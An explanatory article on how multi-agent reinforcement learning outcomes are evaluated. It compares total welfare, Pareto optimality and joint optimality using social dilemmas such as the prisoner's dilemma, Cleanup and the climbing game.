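# Total welfare, Pareto optimality and joint optimality as criteria for evaluating multi-agent learning

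## What is being scored: agents, policies, payoffs and social dilemmas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Applications include warehouse robots, driving, automated trading and competitive games, and researchers also use the method to study how cooperation arises and breaks down.

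More reward means a better result when there is only one agent, but when there are several, one may do well at another's expense, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as a good result for the group. Three criteria for this are total welfare (the agents' combined reward), Pareto optimality (no agent could gain without another losing) and joint optimality (the agents' policies, taken together, are the best available).

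### Agents in a shared environment

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) introduces the vocabulary with a small foraging game. Three robots, each controlled by a separate agent, move about a grid that contains apples. Each robot and apple has a level, and robots next to an apple can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the apple's level.

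The state of this game fully describes the situation at one moment, including where the robots and apples are and which apples remain. At each time step, an agent has six possible actions: move in one of four directions, try to collect an apple, or do nothing. An agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. If agents see only part of the state, their policies use what they have observed so far. The three agents' actions in one step form the joint action, which has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possibilities, and their three policies form the joint policy. The episode ends when no apples remain or time runs out.

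A game of this kind, called a Markov game or stochastic game, consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a transition rule, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. The transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state, given the current state and the joint action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions.

The reward functions are separate from the physics, and changing them changes the game. If every agent receives +1 whenever any robot collects an apple, the three agents are a team. If only the robots involved in collecting an apple receive a reward, the grid, the levels and the moves stay the same, but the agents have a reason to race each other to the light apples while still needing each other for the heavy ones. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls the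 first arrangement cooperative and the second mixed-motive, and reserves "competitive" for games in which the rewards sum to zero, so that one agent's gain is another's loss.

### From one return to a list of returns

The return is the reward that one agent collects over an episode. Designers often discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Since policies and transitions can both involve chance, evaluators work with the expected return. For agent $i$ under joint policy $\pi$ it is

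$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$.

For a single learner, policies can be ranked by expected return. In a toy problem about a Mars rover, Albrecht and colleagues compute that the best possible policy has an expected return of 4.1 with a discount factor of 0.95, and they plot the returns of different learning algorithms against that maximum. The ranking depends on the discount factor, which the designer chooses. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best first move switches from left to right, and the best attainable return falls to 0. Once the discount factor is fixed, though, any two policies can be compared, because either one has a higher expected return or they tie.

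A group of $n$ agents produces $n$ expected returns, and this list is the payoff vector. Three training methods for the foraging robots might produce the payoff vectors (6, 6, 6), (5, 5, 5) and (10, 7, 2). The first method is better than the second for every robot. Compared with the first, the third gives two robots more and one much less. Its total is higher, at 19 instead of 18, but its worst-off robot gets 2 instead of 6. To rank these two methods, an evaluator has to add a rule for trading one agent's return against another's, and different rules give different winners.

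The same gap appears in training. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a Markov game has one value function per agent, each depending on all the agents' policies, so learning in such a game does not optimise any single number. Du and colleagues write, more mildly, that learning objectives are "sometimes less clearly-defined" in the multi-agent case than in the single-agent one.

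### The prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium

The smallest games have one state and one move. With two agents, a table can show the whole game. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. The row agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

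If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so the row agent does not need to predict what the column agent will do. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the column agent. Both defect and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

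Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium: a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, put the idea forward for games with any number of players, and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium as long as the players may randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma it is the only one. From mutual cooperation either agent can move from 3 to 5 by defecting, and from either lopsided outcome the agent holding 0 can move to 1. The equilibrium condition concerns only what an agent can gain by moving alone, which is why it can hold at an outcome that both agents would gladly leave together. (All this is for a single round; repeated play makes further equilibria possible.)

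Policies can also mix the two actions, in which case the payoff vector is an average over the cells, weighted by their probabilities. In Garrido-Merchán's example, the row agent cooperates with probability 0.5 and the column agent with probability 0.25. Both agents cooperate with probability 0.125, only the column agent cooperates with probability 0.125, only the row agent cooperates with probability 0.375, and both defect with probability 0.375. The resulting payoff vector is (1.375, 2.625), so the row agent cooperates more often but receives about half as much as the column agent.

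### What makes a game a social dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is one of a family. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, state the standard conditions for two agents using four letters. $R$ is the payoff to each agent when both cooperate and $P$ the payoff to each when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets $T$ (for temptation) and the cooperator gets $S$ (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma when

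1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection;
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector;
3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation pays more than an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited;
4. either $T > R$, which is the greed condition, or $P > S$, which is the fear condition, or both.

Condition 3 is the least obvious. It holds narrowly with the payoffs above, since 6 is more than 5. If $T$ were 7, two agents could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating, so the name "cooperate" would be misleading.

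"Greed" and "fear" refer to inequalities between payoffs, not to an agent's internal state. Greed means that an agent gets a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating when its partner cooperates, and fear means that the same is true when its partner defects. The prisoner's dilemma has both, while Chicken has only greed and Stag Hunt has only fear. The table uses Leibo and colleagues' payoffs for Chicken and Stag Hunt.

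| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

The difference matters when learners are scored by whether they reach an equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switches to defection lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Two agents that have converged to an equilibrium of this game could therefore be earning 4 each or 1 each. In Chicken, setting randomised policies aside, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one agent gets 4 and the other gets 1.

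When agents' payoffs differ, the social dilemma conditions have to hold for each agent separately. *Fairness over Equality*, a 2026 paper on unequal dilemmas, requires $R_i > P_i$ for agent $i$ and $R_j > P_j$ for agent $j$, and likewise for the other inequalities. Without that requirement, a game could be a dilemma for one agent but not for the other.

#### More than two agents

For larger groups, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replace the four letters with two curves. Let $R_c(\ell)$ be the average payoff of the cooperators when $\ell$ of the $N$ agents cooperate, and $R_d(\ell)$ the average payoff of the defectors. Universal cooperation must give a higher payoff than universal defection, $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$, and a higher payoff than being exploited by defectors. The paper writes this last payoff as $R_c(0)$,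 but a group without cooperators has no cooperators' payoff to average, so the sensible reading is $R_c(1)$, the payoff of a lone cooperator. Fear means that defection has a higher payoff than cooperation when few agents cooperate, and greed means that it has a higher payoff when many do.

To check for either, suppose $\ell$ of the other agents cooperate. An agent that joins them receives $R_c(\ell + 1)$, since there are now $\ell + 1$ cooperators, and one that defects receives $R_d(\ell)$. A Schelling diagram plots these two payoffs against $\ell$. In the two-agent prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation line runs from 0 to 3 and the defection line from 1 to 5, so the defection line is higher throughout. In Chicken, the defection line starts lower (0 against 1) and finishes higher (4 against 3). In Stag Hunt, it starts higher and finishes lower.

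The many-agent definition has no equivalent of condition 3. A game can therefore qualify as a social dilemma even if the group's total payoff is highest when some members defect, so an evaluator should not assume that full cooperation maximizes the total.

#### Cooperation as a property of policies

Cooperating is a single move in a matrix game, but in a Markov game an agent takes hundreds of small actions, none of which is cooperative by itself. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperativeness is a property of the policy and is often a matter of degree. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose expected returns against each other satisfy the four conditions.

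In their game Gathering, for example, two agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam that removes a rival from play for a while after two hits. Firing often counts as defection. The researchers trained one set of policies where apples were plentiful and removals short, which produced fairly peaceful agents, and another where apples were scarce and removals long, which produced aggressive ones. They then paired policies from the two sets and used the returns to estimate $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. The estimates formed a prisoner's dilemma. Such a result depends on where the researcher draws the line between peaceful and aggressive, since many policies fall in between.

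### Public goods and commons

Social dilemmas also differ in how the group fails. In a public-goods game, agents contribute too little because each must give up some of its own payoff to supply something everyone shares, including those who don't contribute. In a commons game, each agent gains by drawing on a shared resource that can run out, so the group takes too much. Hughes and colleagues built a five-agent game of each type, with apples worth 1 each, and later work has widely used versions of both.

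Cleanup is the public-goods game. Apples grow in a field, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in the aquifer that feeds it. Above a certain level of waste none grow, and every episode starts just past that level. Someone must therefore leave the field to clean before anyone can earn anything, and the cleaning also benefits the agents who stay. An agent loses little by cleaning when nobody else does, because the field is bare anyway. Once others are cleaning, it has an incentive to stay in the field and collect apples instead. This fits the classification in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), which attributes defection in Cleanup to greed and defection in a sequential version of Stag Hunt to fear.

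Harvest is the commons game. Apples regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and if agents strip a patch bare, it does not regrow during the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent does best in the short run by picking quickly, but the group does best when agents leave enough apples for the patches to regrow.

Cooperation requires action in Cleanup and restraint in Harvest, so an agent that stands still for a whole episode contributes nothing in the first game and does no damage in the second. Damage is also easier to undo in Cleanup, where agents can clean a polluted aquifer late in an episode, than in Harvest, where they cannot revive a dead patch. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast test environments, accordingly reports a different behavioural measure for each game alongside the returns, counting cleaned water tiles in its version of Cleanup and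 apples left on the map in its version of Harvest.

### What "welfare" refers to

In this field, "welfare" means reward, and the designer of the environment decides what earns reward. In Harvest, each apple is worth 1 and agents can fine each other with a punishment beam, so the total welfare of a run depends on the fines as well as the number of apples picked.

Even within one experiment there can be two candidates for the reward. Hughes and colleagues trained some agents on a modified signal that subtracts a penalty when others earn more than the agent does, and a further penalty when they earn less. In the one-shot, two-agent form of their formula, the utility of agent $i$ is

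$$U_i = r_i - \alpha \max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \beta \max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

Their strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. These weights change the prisoner's dilemma outcome (0, 5) to (−25, 4.75). For the same two actions, an evaluator gets a total of 5 from the environment's rewards and −20.25 from the modified ones.

Neither figure has to match anyone's wellbeing. In Gathering, an agent removed by the beam receives no penalty and loses only the apples it could have collected while it was away. If the designer added a penalty for removal, the same behaviour would produce a lower welfare score. A payoff vector has entries only for the agents, so the interests of customers waiting for parcels from a robot warehouse count only if the designer has included them in some robot's reward.

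## Defining total welfare, Pareto optimality and joint optimality

All three criteria apply to a set $\Pi$ of joint policies available to the agents and use the payoff vector $V(\pi) = (V_1(\pi), \dots, V_n(\pi))$ of each joint policy $\pi$ in that set. The criteria differ in how they compare payoff vectors. The result also depends on which joint policies $\Pi$ contains.

### Total welfare

The total welfare of a joint policy is the sum of the agents' expected returns:

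$$W(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(\pi).$$

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a joint policy welfare-optimal if no other joint policy has higher total welfare. Because total welfare is a single number, an evaluator can use it to rank algorithms or plot a group's progress during training.

The total depends on how much reward the agents collect, but not on which of them collects it. Moving 3 units from one agent to another leaves the total unchanged, and taking 3 from one agent so that another gains 4 raises it, even if the first agent had little. Adding returns also assumes that a unit of reward counts equally for every agent, which the definition of a Markov game does not guarantee.

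### Pareto optimality

A joint policy $\pi'$ Pareto dominates $\pi$ if

$$V_i(\pi') \ge V_i(\pi) \text{ for every agent } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_j(\pi') > V_j(\pi) \text{ for at least one agent } j.$$

A joint policy is Pareto optimal if no joint policy in $\Pi$ dominates it. The payoff vectors of the Pareto-optimal joint policies make up the Pareto frontier. The term "optimal" is slightly misleading because it suggests a single best outcome, while the frontier usually contains many payoff vectors.

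The test for Pareto optimality compares each agent's return only with that same agent's return in other outcomes, so it doesn't require weighing one agent's return against another's. It detects waste, where someone could have had more without anyone else having less. But it gives only a yes-or-no answer, and the dominance relation behind it leaves most pairs of outcomes unranked, because neither outcome dominates if two agents disagree about which is better. If all the returns in two outcomes were independent random draws, the chance that either outcome dominated the other would be 1/2 with two agents, 1/16 with five and 1/512 with ten. Agents in the same environment often do well or badly together, which makes dominance more likely, but evaluators should still expect that it will leave many pairs of training runs unranked when the group is large.

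A joint policy meets a looser standard, weak Pareto optimality, if no other joint policy is strictly better for every agent. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), a paper about learning with several objectives, illustrates the difference with five options, two of which are worth (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). The option worth (0.8, 0.7) dominates the other because it is equal on the first objective and better on the second. But (0.8, 0.2) is still weakly Pareto optimal, because no option exceeds 0.8 on the first objective.

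### Joint optimality

People use "jointly optimal" in two senses. In a team game, every agent receives the same reward and so has the same expected return $V(\pi)$, and a jointly optimal policy is one that maximises $V(\pi)$. The three criteria then select the same policies. Total welfare is $nV(\pi)$, which has the same maximisers as $V(\pi)$, and any joint policy with a lower $V$ leaves every agent worse off than a maximiser does, so only the maximisers are Pareto optimal. As Garrido-Merchán notes, this is why researchers working on cooperative agents can state their objective without ambiguity.

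When the agents' rewards differ, there is no common value to maximise. "Jointly optimal" then means that the joint policy maximises a welfare function $F$, which the evaluator chooses:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} F\big(V_1(\pi), \dots, V_n(\pi)\big).$$

$F$ is usually the sum of the agents' payoffs, but it can be another function. Of the foraging robots' three payoff vectors, (10, 7, 2) is jointly optimal if $F$ is the sum and (6, 6, 6) if $F$ is the minimum. A claim that policies are jointly optimal in a mixed-motive game is therefore incomplete without a specified $F$. Murphy cautions that in such games it "may be impossible to define a single scalar reward across all agents". Adding up the agents' rewards always gives a scalar, but it is difficult to justify using that sum.

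In both senses, joint optimality is a property of the combination of policies, not of any single policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a game whose two-agent version gives the team a reward of 1 if the agents choose different actions from {0, 1} and 0 otherwise. The joint actions (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both optimal, but if agent 1 follows its part of the first and agent 2 follows its part of the second, both choose 0 and the team gets nothing. Showing that neither agent can improve the result alone does not establish joint optimality either. If each agent chooses by tossing a separate fair coin, neither can gain by changing only its own policy, yet the team averages only 0.5.

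### Scoring the prisoner's dilemma

Applied to the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, with no randomisation for now, the criteria give these results.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Pareto optimal | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | yes | no |
| Only the column agent defects | 0, 5 | 5 | yes | no |
| Only the row agent defects | 5, 0 | 5 | yes | no |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | no | yes |

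Mutual cooperation has the highest total welfare, so it is jointly optimal in the default sense. It also Pareto-dominates mutual defection, since both agents get 3 instead of 1.

The outcome (0, 5) is Pareto optimal even though the row agent gets nothing, because every other outcome would give the column agent less. By symmetry, the same holds for (5, 0). Pareto optimality therefore rules out one of the four outcomes, and the three that remain include the worst possible result for each agent.

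Dominance ranks only one of the six pairs of outcomes, placing (3, 3) above (1, 1). Although (0, 5) is Pareto optimal and (1, 1) is not, (0, 5) does not dominate (1, 1), because the row agent gets more under mutual defection. An outcome that is not Pareto optimal is dominated by some available outcome, but not necessarily by every Pareto-optimal one. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves more generally that every policy that is not Pareto optimal is dominated by at least one that is.

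The total ranks five of the six pairs of outcomes and ties the remaining pair, (0, 5) and (5, 0). It also doesn't distinguish either of these outcomes from a fair coin toss to decide who exploits whom, a difference many people would care about. With the coin toss, each agent would expect 2.5, and the total would still be 5.

The game's one equilibrium is its only outcome that is not Pareto optimal, and it has the lowest total. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a designer who asks for agents that reach equilibrium has, in this game, implicitly asked for a total of 2 instead of 6. In other games, an equilibrium can be Pareto optimal. In Murphy's version of Chicken, each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The two equilibria with payoffs (7, 2) and (2, 7) are Pareto optimal. A third equilibrium, in which each driver goes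 straight with probability 1/3, gives each an expected payoff of about 4.67, so (6, 6) dominates it.

The Pareto suboptimality gap, which *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* analyses, measures how far an outcome falls short of Pareto optimality, instead of only whether it does. Roughly, it is the smallest amount one would have to add to every agent's return so that no Pareto-optimal outcome is better for all agents at once. For mutual defection the gap is 2, because adding 2 to each payoff gives (3, 3). The paper proves that a gap of zero guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. For example, the option worth (0.8, 0.2) above has a gap of zero although another option dominates it.

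### Why the highest total is Pareto optimal

The proof takes a few lines and covers more than the plain total. Give each agent a weight $w_i > 0$, and let $\pi$ maximise the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i V_i$ over $\Pi$. Suppose that some $\pi'$ in $\Pi$ dominates $\pi$. Then $V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi)$ is at least zero for every agent and above zero for at least one. Multiplying these differences by positive weights and adding them gives

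$$\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi') - \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) > 0,$$

so $\pi'$ has a higher weighted sum than $\pi$. That contradicts the choice of $\pi$, so no such $\pi'$ exists and $\pi$ is Pareto optimal. Setting every weight to 1 gives the result for total welfare.

The weights have to be strictly positive to rule out dominated options. With weights (1, 0), the options worth (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2) tie at 0.8, and a program that maximises the weighted sum could return the dominated one. An agent with zero weight can lose reward without changing the weighted sum, even if no other agent gains.

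A Pareto-optimal outcome does not always have the highest total. In the prisoner's dilemma, (0, 5) is Pareto optimal with a total of 5, but mutual cooperation has a total of 6. If the agents are weighted differently, (0, 5) has the highest weighted total whenever the column agent's weight is more than 1.5 times the row agent's. For example, with a weight of 1 on the row agent and 3 on the column agent, (0, 5) scores 15, mutual cooperation scores 12 and (5, 0) scores 5.

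### What weighted sums can miss

Trying every combination of positive weights and collecting the best result for each does not always find the whole frontier. One counterexample is a game in which two agents each choose A or B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 4 |

If the agents cannot randomise, (1.5, 1.5) is Pareto optimal, because each alternative leaves one agent with 0. But it does not maximise the weighted sum of payoffs for any non-negative weights that are not both zero. The weighted sums for the three payoff vectors are $4w_1$, $4w_2$ and $1.5(w_1 + w_2)$. The larger of $4w_1$ and $4w_2$ is at least their average, $2(w_1 + w_2)$, which is more than $1.5(w_1 + w_2)$.

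The reason is visible when each payoff vector is plotted as a point, with one agent's return on each axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means moving that line outward as far as it can go while still touching an available point. The point (1.5, 1.5) lies below the segment that joins (4, 0) and (0, 4), so whatever the weights, the line passes it before reaching the last of the other two points.

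Parts of the Pareto frontier also curve inward in Deep Sea Treasure, a learning benchmark in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against fuel. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) tested several algorithms on it. Two that search with weighted sums could not recover the whole frontier, while the paper's own method and another built for deterministic policies found all of it in most runs. The benchmark has one agent with two objectives, but a planner who controls two agents and keeps their returns separate faces the same mathematical problem.

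Now let the agents randomise together. They toss one fair coin that both can see, and both play A on heads and B on tails. Each expects $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2$, so (2, 2) becomes available and dominates (1.5, 1.5). The dent has gone, because mixing two outcomes with a shared coin can produce any point on the segment between them. (These are expected returns. In any single play one agent gets 4 and the other gets 0.)

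*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves that if a single planner may randomise, the available payoff vectors form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies are then exactly those that maximise a weighted sum of payoffs with strictly positive weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that a planner restricted to deterministic policies may need the entire Pareto set if the final scoring rule is not a weighted sum. A planner that may randomise needs only the deterministic policies that maximise a weighted sum for some choice of weights, which it can then mix.

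Weighting the agents' payoffs is a poor way to aim at a particular outcome. With equal weights, (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all score the same, so an optimiser could return any of them. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49 it returns (4, 0), and with the weights swapped it returns (0, 4). No weights make (2, 2) the unique optimum. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows the same pattern for a planner minimising several long-run costs. Every corner of the frontier is optimal for some strictly positive weights, but the best policy under a nonlinear rule can lie in the interior of a face, where it may have to randomise.

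*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that maximizing a weighted sum of payoffs with strictly positive weights can miss Pareto-optimal points when the frontier is curved, even if the set of available payoffs is convex. Suppose the available payoffs fill a quarter of a disc, made up of all non-negative pairs $(V_1, V_2)$ with $V_1^2 + V_2^2 \le 1$. The point (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, because no other point gives the first agent 1. But any strictly positive weights select a point that gives the second agent a positive payoff. Weights of 100 and 1, for example, select roughly (0.99995, 0.01). Only a weight of zero on the second agent selects (1, 0), and in other cases zero weights can select dominated points.

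Che and colleagues close the gap by maximising a weighted sum of payoffs in rounds. The first round may give some agents zero weight, each later round chooses among the outcomes that tied for best in the previous round, and the last round gives every agent a positive weight. They prove that, when the available payoffs form a closed convex set, an outcome is Pareto optimal if and only if some sequence of these rounds selects it. For a finite table game in which the agents can randomise together, one round with positive weights is enough, because the set of payoffs has flat faces.

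### Which policies count as available

Both "Pareto optimal" and "jointly optimal" are relative to $\Pi$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes four nested classes of policy for a single decision-maker. The narrowest contains policies that always take the same action in a given state. The next adds randomisation, the third also lets the choice depend on the time step, and the widest lets it depend on everything that has happened so far. Narrow classes have practical advantages. Policies that depend on a long history are hard to store, and a doctor may struggle to explain why a patient's treatment was chosen at random.

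For one agent with one reward, the choice of policy class often makes no difference. If the problem has finitely many states and actions and the agent sees the state, some policy in the narrowest class achieves the best discounted return that any policy can, as Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*. The choice does matter when the payoff is a vector. Enlarging $\Pi$ never lowers the maximum total, and a dominated policy stays dominated because the policy that dominates it is still available. But a Pareto optimal policy may stop being Pareto optimal, because the larger class may contain a policy that dominates it.

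#### Randomness, separate or shared

The A/B game shows this in two steps. With deterministic policies, (1.5, 1.5) is Pareto optimal. If each agent may toss its own coin, they choose the same action half the time and different actions half the time, and each expects

$$\tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 1.5 = 1.75.$$

So (1.75, 1.75) dominates (1.5, 1.5) and is Pareto optimal among pairs of independent policies. With a shared coin, the agents can reach (2, 2), which dominates (1.75, 1.75).

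The middle step also shows why results about a single planner need not hold for separate agents. Independent coins can produce (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.75, 1.75), but not (2, 2), so the frontier still curves inward. No weighted sum selects (1.75, 1.75), for the same reason that none selected (1.5, 1.5). An evaluator who varies the weights to find the frontier of decentralised policies can therefore miss parts of it, even though every agent can randomise.

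Policies that are Pareto optimal within one class can remain so when the class is widened. In an example from Feinstein and colleagues, a controller's first move determines which of two costs it incurs from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two deterministic choices have costs of (9, 0) and (0, 9), and choosing by a fair coin has an expected cost of (4.5, 4.5). All three are Pareto optimal, so randomising only adds a compromise.

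In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation also stays Pareto optimal when the agents share a coin, because the third dilemma condition, $2R > T + S$, makes the total payoff higher when both cooperate than when either agent exploits the other.

#### Memory

Memory can sometimes replace randomness. *Divide and Conquer* describes a courier that can either collect a package, for a reward of (3, 0), or deliver one, for (0, 3), and always returns to the same state. Without memory or randomness, the courier must repeat one action forever, which yields (30, 0) or (0, 30) with a discount factor of 0.9. A courier that remembers its last action can alternate, which yields about (15.8, 14.2). A memoryless courier that collects with probability 0.526 at every step gets the same result. This agrees with a theorem, cited by Feinstein and colleagues, that memory adds no new points to the Pareto frontier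 for a controller that sees the state and may randomise.

That theorem fails for agents that cannot see the state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an example with a shared reward. The world has two states that neither agent can tell apart. The team gains $R$ if both agents choose A in the first state or both choose B in the second, and loses $R$ otherwise. After a correct choice, the world switches to the other state.

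| What the agents may use | Joint behaviour | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coins, no memory | Each chooses A or B at random | $-R/2$ |
| A shared coin, no memory | Both choose A or both choose B | 0 |
| Two memory states each, no coin | Both alternate between A and B | $R$ |

With separate coins, both agents make the right choice only a quarter of the time, and no other pair of independent memoryless policies does better from both starting states. With a shared coin, they are right half the time. If they know the starting state and can remember whether it is A's or B's turn, they are right every time. The separate-coin policies can thus be the best in their class and still earn $1.5R$ less at every step than policies with a little memory. The paper also proves that, from a known starting state, agents with a shared reward can always make up for the lack of a shared coin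 with enough memory, but it leaves open how much they need.

#### Identical policies and central control

Training methods can narrow $\Pi$ as well. A common shortcut is to train one policy and give every agent a copy. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows how much this can cost, using the full version of the game about choosing different actions. An even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. Agents with different policies can earn 1 every time. If all of them choose 0 with the same probability $\theta$, the expected reward is

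$$2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2},$$

which is highest at $\theta = 1/2$, where it equals $2/2^n$. That is 1/2 for two agents and 1/512 for ten. A training run that finds the best shared policy for ten agents has solved its optimisation problem perfectly and collects about 0.2% of the available reward.

The widest class usually belongs to a central controller that receives every agent's observations and chooses the joint action. Murphy points out that a policy learned this way needs all of those observations when it runs, and that the approach may scale poorly as the number of agents grows. The central controller's maximum is an upper limit for separate agents, but they may be unable to reach it however well they learn.

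Some evaluators also require that no agent can gain by deviating, which narrows the set in a different way. In Chicken with the payoffs above, a planner gets a total of 12 by having both drivers swerve. That is not an equilibrium, since either driver could go straight and get 7 instead of 6. The best equilibrium with independent policies has a total of 9.33. Garrido-Merchán adds a shared random signal that privately recommends an action to each driver. The probability is 1/2 that both are told to swerve, and 1/4 for each of the two outcomes in which only one is. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and so gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve expects 4.67 either way. Neither can gain by disobeying, and the total rises to 10.5, the highest for any equilibrium with such a signal. The best total for independent policies in equilibrium is therefore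 89% of the maximum for equilibria with a shared signal, and 78% of the planner's total.

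## Checking whether interests are shared, opposed or mixed

Before applying any of the three criteria, an evaluator should check how the agents' interests relate, because in some games a criterion does not distinguish good algorithms from bad ones. Interests are shared if every agent ranks the available joint policies in the same order. Two agents' interests are opposed if one ranks the joint policies in the reverse of the other's order. Otherwise, interests are mixed.

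The reward code is often enough to tell whether interests are shared, opposed or mixed. They are shared if every agent receives the same reward at each step, opposed if the rewards at each step add up to a constant, and mixed if neither is true. The value of the constant matters when agents can affect how long an episode lasts. If the rewards add up to 1 at every step, the undiscounted total is 10 for a 10-step episode and 50 for a 50-step episode, so the agents have a common interest in playing on. If they add up to 0, the total is 0 however long the episode lasts.

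### Shared reward

In a team game, all agents receive the same return, so the three criteria select the same policies and rank all the others the same way. The evaluator needs only the shared return.

Agents that share a goal can still fail to reach it. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with the climbing game, in which agent A chooses a row, agent B chooses a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

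| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), worth 11 to each agent. It is a Nash equilibrium, but so is (a1, b1), because if only one agent switches actions, its payoff drops from 7 to 6 or less. (a1, b1) therefore passes a test for equilibrium, although it fails all three criteria.

Claus and Boutilier's agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of the value of each action and moves it towards each new reward $r$ by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference:

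$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,(r - Q(a)).$$

Early in training, both agents act almost at random. Against a random partner, a0 averages −6.3, a1 averages −7.7 and a2 averages 3.7, so agent A comes to favour a2. Agent B favours b2 for the same reason, and the pair starts out at (a2, b2), which yields 5. Agent B then finds that b1 yields 6 against a2 and switches to it. Agent A then finds that a1 yields 7 against b1 and switches too, and the pair stays at (a1, b1). If B plays only b0 and b1, it must choose b0 more than 77% of the time before a0 becomes A's best action, and B has no reason to do that while A plays a1.

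Claus and Boutilier also studied learners that observe their partner's actions and keep a separate estimate for each cell of the table, but the extra information did not help much. These learners can know that (a0, b0) is worth 11, but they weight the cells by how often the partner has chosen each action, and so rate a0 about as poorly as the simpler learners do. Claus and Boutilier prove that, under suitable conditions on learning and exploration, both kinds of learner almost surely converge to an equilibrium, though it may not be the best one.

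*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the problem as a shadowed equilibrium, in which the good action looks bad unless the partner already chooses its counterpart often enough. The paper finds that giving a critic (the component that estimates values) access to all agents' information does not by itself make cooperation easier to learn. In *AgentMixer* (2024), nearly all the deep-learning methods compared on the climbing game settled on a local optimum. One of the two that reached the optimal payoff of 11 lets the second agent see the first agent's action before choosing, which removes much of the difficulty. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game to test whether algorithms can escape local optima.

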